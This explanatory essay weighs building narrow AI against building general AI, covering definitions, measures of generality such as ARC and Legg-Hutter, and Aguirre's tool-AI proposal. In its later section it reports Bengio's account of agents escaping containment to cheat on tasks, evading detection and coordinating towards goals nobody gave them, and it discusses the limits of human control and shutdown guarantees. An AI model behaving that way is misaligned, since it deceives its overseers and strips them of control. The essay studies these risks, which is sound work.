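# Narrow AI Tools or Artificial General Intelligence: The Distinction as a Guide to What to Build

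## What narrow and general AI are, and the proposal to choose between them

Narrow artificial intelligence (narrow AI), such as a chess program or an image classifier, is software that developers build and train for one task or a few related tasks, and it is of little use for anything else. General-purpose AI, such as ChatGPT or Claude, performs many different tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means general-purpose AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and superintelligence means AI that is far better than humans at nearly all of them. Some researchers and campaigners propose that humanity build powerful narrow systems but not AGI. Their main reason is that they think people can control a narrow system, which includes predicting, limiting, correcting and switching it off, and they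 doubt that people will be able to control AGI in the same way.

Researchers already use this distinction to set the scope of their reports. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence for policymakers, covers models that perform a variety of tasks and leaves out those specialised for one function. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which more than 100 participants discussed at a meeting in May 2026, uses much the same definition and excludes self-driving cars as narrow. "Narrow" describes only how many jobs a system can do, so a narrow system can still be powerful or dangerous. A self-driving car, for example, acts on its own in the physical world and can kill people.

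### How developers train a model

An ordinary program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. Almost all modern AI is instead built from neural networks, which are very large mathematical formulas containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers choose how to score the network, and an automatic procedure searches for weights that score well.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, uses image recognition to explain how a neural network is trained. The network receives a picture and produces a probability for each possible label. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the correct label. The training procedure works out how the score would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts the weights in the direction that improves it. After a huge number of repetitions,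 the network can label pictures that were not in its training data. Nobody writes a description of a cat into the network, and it is hard to tell from the finished weights how it recognises one.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Aguirre puts the training of models such as GPT-4 at about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. If every human on Earth did one calculation every five seconds without stopping, they would need around a billion years to match that. The largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards*, a lawyers' summary of the safety report. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

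A language model is first trained on a task that sounds as narrow as chess, predicting what comes next in a stretch of text. But people write about nearly everything they do. A network that can multiply has the best chance of predicting what follows "17 × 24 =", and a network that has kept track of the suspects will do better on the last chapter of a detective story. Training on text from every field therefore rewards a network for picking up many of the skills that produced the text, which is why Aguirre thinks it misleading to call language models narrow. This explains why language models have such a broad range of skills, but developers can't use it to predict which skills will appear next. GPT-4 turned out to have many abilities that its trainers had neither predicted nor intended.

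Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding answers that people judge to be good. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since early 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models larger.

The last step turns a model that answers questions into an agent, a system that acts towards a goal. Developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, a document editor or a machine that runs code. The user states a goal in words, and the model produces a command. The surrounding software carries out the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to produce its next command. This loop can run for many steps without anyone approving each one. A narrow system can also be an agent, as the self-driving car is, but a general model with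 general tools can act in any domain its tools reach.

### AlphaFold and GPT-6

AlphaFold is the narrow system that supporters of the proposal like best, and Aguirre lists it among the standard examples. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely defines what it does in the cell. Finding one shape in the laboratory often took a year or more. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence in minutes or hours. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, Google DeepMind began developing it in 2018 and trained it on sequences and on structures already determined in laboratories. In 2020 the second version dominated CASP, a blind test that compares predictions with experimental structures not yet public.

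DeepMind has released a database of more than 200 million predicted protein structures. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaFold* that over 3 million researchers have used the database. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

AlphaFold is no use outside its family of problems. It cannot answer a question in English, write up an experiment or order a reagent. Even within structural biology, it is limited because many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and predicting those shapes remains hard. The third version, from 2024, also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and potential drugs. DeepMind built other models for related tasks, including AlphaMissense and AlphaGenome, which assess genetic mutations, and AlphaProteo, which designs new proteins that bind to a chosen target.

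OpenAI has applied a general-purpose language model, GPT-6, to the same field. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that models of this family can design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code. A user can describe the desired shape and position in ordinary sentences. The tests covered 14 kinds of protein task, including design, docking small molecules and ranking mutations by their effects, according to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026). A partner company, Onava, made 322 of the small designed proteins and found that 35, about 11%, bound to their intended targets. On a standard problem of building a protein around a fixed structural fragment, OpenAI's models succeeded 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

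Protein research offers some evidence for both narrow and general AI. One general system now does work for which DeepMind built several narrow ones, and sometimes does it better than a specialist. But OpenAI's models are weak at AlphaFold's own task, predicting a whole structure from a sequence, and the researchers relied on specialised structure-prediction tools to choose which designs to make.

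### Where the words come from

The oldest pair of terms in this debate, "weak" and "strong" AI, concerns whether a program has a mind, not how many tasks it can do. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, defined weak AI as the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He attacked the strong view by imagining a man in a room who follows English rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. The man's answers pass for those of a native speaker, yet he understands no Chinese. On Searle's account, a machine could outperform people at everything and still have no mind.

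Later writers used "strong" and "weak" to describe the breadth of an AI system's abilities. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, and paired it with "narrow AI". The evidence that "narrow AI" comes from Kurzweil is a recollection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2007), who believed he had picked up the term from one of Kurzweil's books. Goertzel applied it to systems that are highly intelligent in a single domain, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. He disliked calling them "weak AI", since Deep Blue was a rather strong chess player. The confusion has persisted, and Aguirre's table of terms still lists "weak AI" as related to "narrow AI".

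The term "AGI" has two origins. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI and wanted a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and the book came out under that title in 2005. Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had used the phrase in 1997. Gubrud's paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, contains the earliest known use of the term. It warns about arms races and argues that advanced artificial general intelligence is dangerous, defining it as AI that rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, reasons with general knowledge, and can stand in for human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation.

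People disagree about what counts as AGI. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* notes that some computer scientists think language models have already achieved it. Aguirre's standard for "full" AGI is that a system match top human experts across essentially all cognitive tasks, which no single person could do.

### From tools to a ban on superintelligence

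On 11 May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a long criticism of an organisation that worked on the dangers of AGI. Karnofsky thought the institute had simply assumed that an AGI would be an agent pursuing a goal. He gave the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver to accept it or ask for another. An agent would perform the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself. Karnofsky argued that developers could build even an AGI to display its results without acting on them, and that such a "tool-AGI" would be extraordinarily useful and far safer than an agent.

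The narrow-AI proposal developed from Karnofsky's idea of tool AI, but the two differ. Karnofsky divided systems that advise from systems that act. A system of any breadth can advise, so tool AI can be general. According to the glossary of the forum LessWrong, the term generally refers to AGI. The glossary also records an early reply in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that tool AI would raise similar difficulties of specification and safety.

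Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, dated 5 March 2025, made breadth part of the proposal. Aguirre asks governments to "close the gates" to AI that is all three of highly autonomous, highly general and smarter than humans, partly by capping the computation that developers may use. He wants "Tool AI" instead, a term he uses more loosely than Karnofsky did. Aguirre's tools combine narrow systems with general-purpose AI of about average human ability, under guaranteed control. He does not intend the restriction to be permanent, and humanity might choose to build more powerful systems once it has the science and the institutions to do so safely.

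By September 2026 the demand had reached parliaments. Bills in the United States and the United Kingdom sought to ban superintelligence, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the ban proposed by Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). On 23 September, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, by the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. A day later, in a *Statement* on world leaders' speeches at the United Nations, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

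A ban on superintelligence would restrict less than choosing narrow AI over general AI would. It would still allow the general-purpose models now on sale and, under some definitions, AGI.

### The argument

Without the differences between its advocates, the case for building narrow systems and not AGI comes to three sentences:

1. People can keep narrow systems under control.
2. People cannot keep general systems under control, at least once these match or exceed skilled humans.
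3. Narrow systems can give people most of what they want from AI.

Aguirre defends all three, although his own plan leaves room for general systems of moderate ability. On controlling narrow systems, he observes that a top chess program makes moves no human could foresee but generally does nothing except play chess, so its range of behaviour is predictable. The domains that general-purpose AI can affect and the sorts of things it does may also be unpredictable, and Aguirre concludes that a superhuman version would be "inherently uncontrollable". But he also remarks that predictable scope and behaviour are another way to define narrow AI. If so, the claim that narrow systems can be controlled is close to true by definition, and the hard question is which real systems count as narrow.

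On benefits, he holds that developers could probably devise a score for nearly any discrete, well-defined task a person can do, and train a narrow system to beat the person at it. This depends largely on the task being well-defined. Researchers can check a predicted protein structure against a measured one, but nobody has a comparable score for running a hospital or choosing which scientific problem to work on for the next ten years.

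The policy depends more on the two claims about control than on the claim about benefits. Giving up AGI adds little safety if narrow systems also escape human control, and it is pointless if people can control AGI. If most of the benefits depend on generality, the policy might still be right, but it would require people to give up far more.

Developers have meanwhile pursued general AI. Aguirre notes that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began with the specific goal of developing AGI, and in December 2026 the strongest public models are general-purpose systems that work as agents. DeepMind has dissolved the dedicated AlphaFold team, though the database and prediction server remain available. John Moult, the biologist who co-founded CASP, is not surprised, because the team had solved the problem it set itself. There may also have been a commercial reason, since Scientific American reports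 that AlphaFold brought Google prestige but little direct revenue. Jumper announced in June that he was leaving for Anthropic, which makes general-purpose models.

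## What generality means and how it is measured

People call an AI system general for at least three different reasons: it can already do many tasks, it learns new tasks quickly, or what it learns in one field helps it in another. These abilities usually go together in humans. Someone who plays chess well had to learn the game, and could probably have learned something else instead. But a machine can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, a developer could install a thousand separate skills in a system that cannot learn anything new. Learning ability can also exist without existing skills, as in a newborn baby, who can learn almost anything despite being able to do almost nothing yet.

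The proposal to build narrow AI instead of AGI depends on telling the two apart. Researchers have devised several measures of generality, but these sometimes differ on which of two systems is more general.

### Counting the tasks a system can do

The most direct way to measure generality is to list tasks and count how many a system does well. In 2023 Google DeepMind presented "Levels of AGI", a grid by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues. Its rows rate performance against people. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists the upper levels: a "Competent" system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The columns separate narrow systems, which do one or more clearly scoped tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical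 tasks and can learn new skills. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, is a Virtuoso in the narrow column.

The grid has several grades of performance but only two of generality. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this and proposed five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between narrow and general. Both changes add categories for systems that fit neither of the original columns.

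Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, turned the list of tasks into a score. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its cognitive skills. They chose which skills to count using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from over a century of test results. The score covers ten domains worth 10 points each, and 100 points means AGI. It leaves out physical skills, as well as autonomy, which is a separate property.

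| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues scored only these two models, and both are now well behind the best models. The zero for long-term memory storage means neither model could keep what it had just experienced, such as the gist of a story, and recall it later.

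Psychology supplies the theory but not the scoring rules. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that whoever applies the definition still chooses how to weight each domain, adapt human tests to machines and add up the results. Tests designed for people also reveal less about machines. People who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, so even a short test gives some evidence about abilities it leaves out. A machine can be superhuman at chess and unable to name a colour, so its score on ten domains is weaker evidence about an eleventh than a person's would be.

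In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) have since proposed doing without a total score. Their ten faculties include metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and social cognition, neither of which is among the ten domains above. They would give the same unpublished tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show, for each faculty, what percentage of people the system outperforms. They expect a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

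### Why the choice of average matters

A profile of scores is more informative than a single number, but ranking systems requires combining the scores. Suppose system A scores 100 on one task and 0 on nine others, while system B scores 10 on all ten. The arithmetic mean, which adds the scores and divides by ten, is 10 for both. The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, is 10 for system B but 0 for system A, because a single zero makes the product zero.

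This doesn't happen only with exact zeros. If A scored 1 on each of its nine weak tasks, its arithmetic mean would rise to 10.9, slightly above B's, but its geometric mean would be only about 1.6. The same calculation changes the picture for real models:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| A: 100 on one task, 0 on nine | 10 | 0 |
| B: 10 on all ten tasks | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 0 |
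| GPT-5 | 57 | 0 |
| GPT-5, if it scored 30% on memory storage | 60 | 54 |

The last row, adapted from a simulation in Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), shows one modest improvement adding 3 points under one average and 54 under the other. Fourati argues that the arithmetic mean lets strengths hide failures, and that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every area. Because strict averages penalize uneven systems very heavily, he proposes combining the results of a range of averages, from lenient to strict. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24 and GPT-4 scores 7.

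These results depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaces each one with a tiny positive number. He then reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but a replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved it.

Which average is better depends on the purpose. The geometric mean is the better guide to how a system would do in most jobs, because an employee who can't remember yesterday's instructions will struggle in most of them, however good they are at mathematics. But a zero for memory matters little to somebody who only wants help with mathematics.

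### Scoring a system in every possible environment

All these tests use a list of tasks that somebody chose. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid choosing by including every task that a computer could simulate. They start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and express it as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

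- **π** (pi) is the agent, meaning whatever chooses the actions.
- **μ** (mu) is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It receives the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer can simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
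- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight the environment receives. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- **Σ** means "add up", and **Υ** (upsilon) is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description gets about 1/1,000,000. Some weighting is unavoidable because infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

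The agent starts without knowing which environment it is in and has to find out by acting. Any reward it misses while learning lowers its score. Its score under the formula therefore depends on both what it can do at the start and how quickly it learns.

The chess computer Deep Blue ranks below a very basic learner on Legg and Hutter's measure. Deep Blue gets a high reward in chess, but chess is a single environment with a very small weight, and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. The basic learner keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. It picks the action that looks best 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. It would be hopeless at chess, but it ranks higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

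The formula is useful as a definition, but nobody can calculate it, because no program can work out K for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), which Legg co-wrote, presents a version for use on real agents. Which of two agents scores higher can also depend on the choice of reference machine, the idealised computer on which the shortest programs run. It is not clear that people would score well. Legg and Hutter note that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and suggest that some learning algorithms might score nearly as well as people.

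### Measuring how quickly a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that measuring skill is the wrong way to measure intelligence. A person's chess skill is evidence of a general ability to learn, he argues, because nobody is born knowing chess, but a chess program's skill is mainly evidence of its developers' intelligence. Developers can often improve a program's skill at a task by supplying more training data or by writing their own knowledge into the program.

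Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. For a single task, the idea is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts, and experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the final solution that the system cannot get from its starting state and the simplest program that handles the training examples. It is zero if that program also works on the test. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, and both start with priors of 0.2, but one needs experience of 0.1 and the other 0.4. The score is divided by the sum of priors and experience, which is 0.3 for the first system and 0.6 for the second, so the first scores twice as high.

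The full formula averages this over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope:

I = average over tasks T of [ ω × θ × Σ Pr(C) × GD ÷ (P + E) ]

Here I is the system's intelligence, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, a sequence of training experiences that brings the system to that level, and Pr(C) is its probability. GD, P and E are generalisation difficulty, priors and experience. A system that starts with all its skills built in gets a low score, even if it can do every task in the scope.

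Chollet's quantities also depend on the lengths of shortest programs, so he built a practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object. The third edition, ARC-AGI-3, uses small turn-based games without instructions, so the player must also work out the goal.

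AI systems have improved quickly at these games. GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize, which runs the test, had about 500 members of the public play the games and counted their actions. Its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. By this measure, a general-purpose model now learns unfamiliar games more efficiently than a typical person.

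However, the action count covers only what happens inside the game, not the enormous amount of text and code the model was trained on, some of which Chollet's formula would count as priors. Scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's system for preserving its earlier reasoning. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole, including its tools, although they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

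### Carrying skill from one domain to another

Learning quickly and transferring knowledge are different abilities. A system might master every new game in an hour and still start from nothing each time. Chollet gives a formula for how much of a second task remains to be learned by a system that has solved the first:

H(S₂ | S₁) ÷ H(S₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the shortest programs that solve the two tasks. H(S₂) is the length of the second program, and H(S₂ | S₁) is the length of the shortest program that can produce it when given the first. A result near 0 means solving the first task almost solves the second, as with chess and a slightly altered version of it. A result near 1 means solving the first hardly helps with the second, which is probably true of chess and protein folding.

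Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers had worked on it. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), Goertzel treats this limitation as the mark of narrow AI, which people usually have to reprogram or reconfigure if the context or task changes even a little. Aguirre similarly defines narrow AI partly as AI that must be retrained before it can take on new tasks.

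*Continual-ARC* (2026) tests transfer by training a system on a long stream of ARC puzzles, with new kinds arriving throughout. The researchers then freeze the system and test it on new examples of the puzzles in the stream, to measure what it has memorised, and on 100 puzzles that never appeared there, to measure whether its learning carries over. Systems that learned from more users at once received more varied training data and did better on the unseen puzzles. But both tests use only coloured-grid puzzles, so the experiment measures transfer between rules of one kind and can't show whether practice at puzzles would help with law or chemistry.

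### MuZero, a general method that produces narrow players

DeepMind's MuZero shows that the measures can give very different results for the same work. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) applied a single learning method to three board games and 57 Atari video games without supplying the rules of any of them.

MuZero represents the current board or screen as a list of numbers. It learns to predict how those numbers will change after each possible move, what reward will follow, which moves look promising and how favorable the situation is. To choose a move, it uses these predictions to simulate possible sequences of play, running 800 simulations per move in the board games and 50 in Atari. In the board games, it matched the superhuman play of AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that, unlike MuZero, was given the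 rules. In Atari, it beat the previous best method in 42 of the 57 games.

The method is general, but each training run produces a network that plays one game. In Chollet's terms, the method is an "intelligent system", which acquires skills, and the finished network is a "skill program", which merely has one. A finished chess network belongs in the narrow column of DeepMind's grid, as AlphaGo does, and would score close to zero in the ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues. It would score about as low as Deep Blue on Legg and Hutter's formula. The whole method, still able to learn, should score much higher on that formula if it is treated as the agent, because it can learn patterns in many kinds of game.

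The method does less well on efficiency. The main version trained on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, which is over ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version designed to need less data used 200 million, or about 39 days. Each game's network also starts from scratch, so learning chess doesn't help with Go. People had to reconfigure the method too, for example by changing how it receives its input and how many simulations it runs, which counts against its generality on Goertzel's test.

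MuZero matters for the narrow-AI proposal because it shows that "build only narrow systems" can apply either to finished networks or to the method that trains them. The finished chess network can only play chess, but someone with the training code and enough computing power can train a new specialist network for any game that suits the method. Under a policy that covered only finished networks, all 60 would count as narrow, and the general method that made them would be missed.

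### Whether generality has a threshold

None of these measures has a natural point at which narrow AI becomes general. Legg and Hutter's formula gives a sliding scale. Hendrycks and colleagues set a threshold of 100 points, but it depends on their choice of a well-educated adult as the standard. Chollet describes his own threshold for solving a task as subjective. According to Goertzel, real systems have varying degrees of limited generality, and people are unlikely to have reached the maximum.

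Some critics fault the concept itself. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions and that humans do not have general-purpose minds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor maintain in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) that no capability threshold will have sudden effects on the world. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) collects rival definitions, including one that calls for "a multidimensional scorecard, not a single yes/no proposition".

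In December 2025 Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as an AI researcher at Meta, said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which he said people play badly because they cannot search through enough moves or remember enough positions. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that the brain is still extremely general, because a system with its kind of architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

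LeCun and Hassabis both accept that people are not equally good at everything. They disagree largely about whether a very wide but limited range deserves the word "general". LeCun's argument is good against universality, which Chollet also rejects as a goal for AI. It is much weaker against Chollet's own use of "generality", which covers only the tasks and domains of human experience. Hassabis's criterion would exclude very little in practice, because even a system that needed a million years to learn to drive would pass it.

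LeCun and several co-authors later proposed replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". They sort existing definitions by whether they emphasise learning or doing, and by the range of tasks they cover, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with superhuman adaptable intelligence*. They also object that a definition limited to human abilities cannot be general, which is partly a dispute about words. But their sorting supports the more serious criticism that people who argue about AGI are often measuring different things.

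The main reply is that a scale without a sharp boundary can still have clear ends. Chollet's own scale starts with a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible continuation and does not generalise at all. It ends with people, who can handle tasks that none of their ancestors met.

The choice of weights and averages affects which of two systems ranks higher only when each is better at something substantial. AlphaFold, for example, would score at or near zero in all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' domains. GPT-5 scores higher in nine and no lower in the tenth, so no set of weights for those domains could put AlphaFold ahead. If protein folding were added as an eleventh domain, with AlphaFold scoring 100% and GPT-5 scoring 0%, GPT-5 would still lead by about 52% to 9% under equal weights. AlphaFold would lead only if protein folding counted for more than about 36% of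 the total, four times an equal share.

This reply is enough to preserve the distinction between AlphaFold and GPT-5, but it doesn't settle how to classify cases in the middle of the scale. These include MuZero's training method and the general-purpose systems of about average human ability that Aguirre would allow. A law would have to draw its line somewhere among them.

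## How generality differs from capability and autonomy

People use "narrow versus general" for at least three different contrasts. The first is generality, the range of tasks a system can do. The second is capability, how well it does them, as when somebody dismisses a product as "just narrow AI". The third is autonomy, how far a system acts over many steps without human direction. In this last sense, "narrow AI" means a tool that acts only when instructed, and "general AI" means an agent that acts on its own.

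A system can be general, capable or autonomous without having the other two properties. AlphaFold is narrow but extremely good at its task. A self-driving car is also narrow, but it drives without a person approving each turn. A small language model on a phone can write about almost anything, but not very well and only when prompted. The difference matters for policy because a rule against general systems would stop the phone model and allow the car, while a rule against autonomous systems would do the reverse.

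### Aguirre's three properties

Aguirre suggests reading AGI as "autonomous general intelligence", using "intelligence" to mean capability. He considers the danger most acute when all three properties are high. Each makes control harder. A general system can affect many domains, so people have more to watch. A very capable one does work that people can't easily check. An autonomous one keeps acting without waiting for correction.

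An appendix to his essay gives a test for whether each property is "strong":

- Autonomy is strong if a system can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or if people can easily make it do so. Trading bots and self-driving cars pass. GPT-4 and image classifiers fail.
- Generality is strong if a system has a wide range of uses, does tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 and MuZero pass. AlphaFold, self-driving cars and image generators fail.
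- Capability is strong if a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do this across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 pass. GPT-4 and Siri fail.

Generality, capability and autonomy can each be high or low, which gives eight combinations. Most of the examples below are Aguirre's, and the rest follow from his tests.

| Autonomy | Generality | Capability | Example |
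|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | Siri, as of early 2025 |
| High | Low | Low | A simple trading or auction-bidding bot |
| Low | High | Low | A small language model; GPT-4, as Aguirre classed it in early 2025 |
| Low | Low | High | AlphaFold |
| High | Low | High | A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert |
| High | High | Low | A personal assistant that can run only simple errands |
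| Low | High | High | o3, if people use it only to answer questions |
| High | High | High | GPT-6 working as an agent |

Aguirre considers systems with one strong property the least problematic, and thinks those with two will take major effort to manage. His proposed rules get stricter as the number of strong properties rises.

Some of the placements are debatable. In *AI*, a July 2025 episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, Aguirre described a self-driving car as autonomous but not very smart or general. By his written test, though, a car that drives as well as an expert is highly capable, because the test covers only the tasks a system does best. MuZero is a doubtful example of generality, since each finished network plays only one game. The row for o3 is also hard to justify, because the autonomy test includes what people can easily make a system do, and OpenAI had already built a research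 agent, Deep Research, on a version of o3.

Other placements are out of date. GPT-4 may still belong where Aguirre put it, but it no longer represents general-purpose AI. In March 2025 he wrote that general systems mostly worked as assistants and took few actions on their own, largely because they weren't competent enough. He thought that only humans combined all three properties. In September 2026 *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on assigned tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them. It is debatable whether GPT-6 matches experts across a broad enough range to pass the capability test. But it designs proteins and learns unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, so it is now hard to call the last row empty.

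The properties also affect each other. Aguirre gives the example of a task with 20 steps that must all go right. If a system gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes the task about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). At 99.9% per step, it would succeed about 98% of the time. People can therefore leave a model alone for longer when it makes fewer mistakes, even if nobody set out to make it autonomous.

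Aguirre accepts that pushing hard to increase any one property tends to raise the others. He thinks it may be especially difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily turn into an agent. Two possible approaches he mentions are deliberately training models to be poor at planning and building "oracles" that answer questions but avoid those about what to do.

### What "Tool AI" includes

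Aguirre's "Tool AI" covers much more than narrow AI, and more than Karnofsky's tools, which only advise. It includes narrow systems, general systems with roughly human ability, and smart, general oracles. It also includes systems that act on their own, if someone can guarantee limits on what they do.

Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a number for the probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers supply in other safety-critical fields. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a human can always shut the program down. In March 2025 researchers could prove such things only for short programs and simple properties, but he hoped that AI would help them do so for much larger programs. He doesn't claim that every tool is safe, since a chainsaw can injure people, but he thinks that danger is different in kind from the danger of keeping a pet tiger.

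The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, used the term even more broadly in his essay "The Hopium Wars" and in the discussion that followed. He defined tool AI as AI that people can control, and said that safety standards should prohibit any system without a quantitative guarantee of that control. Commenters on LessWrong objected that most readers would expect a tool to be like a hammer, which does nothing on its own. Under Tegmark's definition, an agent that operates independently would also be a tool if people could control it in some sense. One commenter concluded that "tool AI" was a new name for what researchers already called safe, aligned or controllable AI, and that the advice to build it amounted to "build AI safely".

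The objection is right about the definition. If "tool" means "controllable", then the claim that tools are controllable is true by definition and doesn't help anyone decide what to build. But Tegmark's proposal includes more than the definition. When a commenter asked earlier in the discussion whether tool AI is really safer, he answered that companies would have to show that their products met the standards, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. This requirement is a real policy, but it would work just as well without the word "tool".

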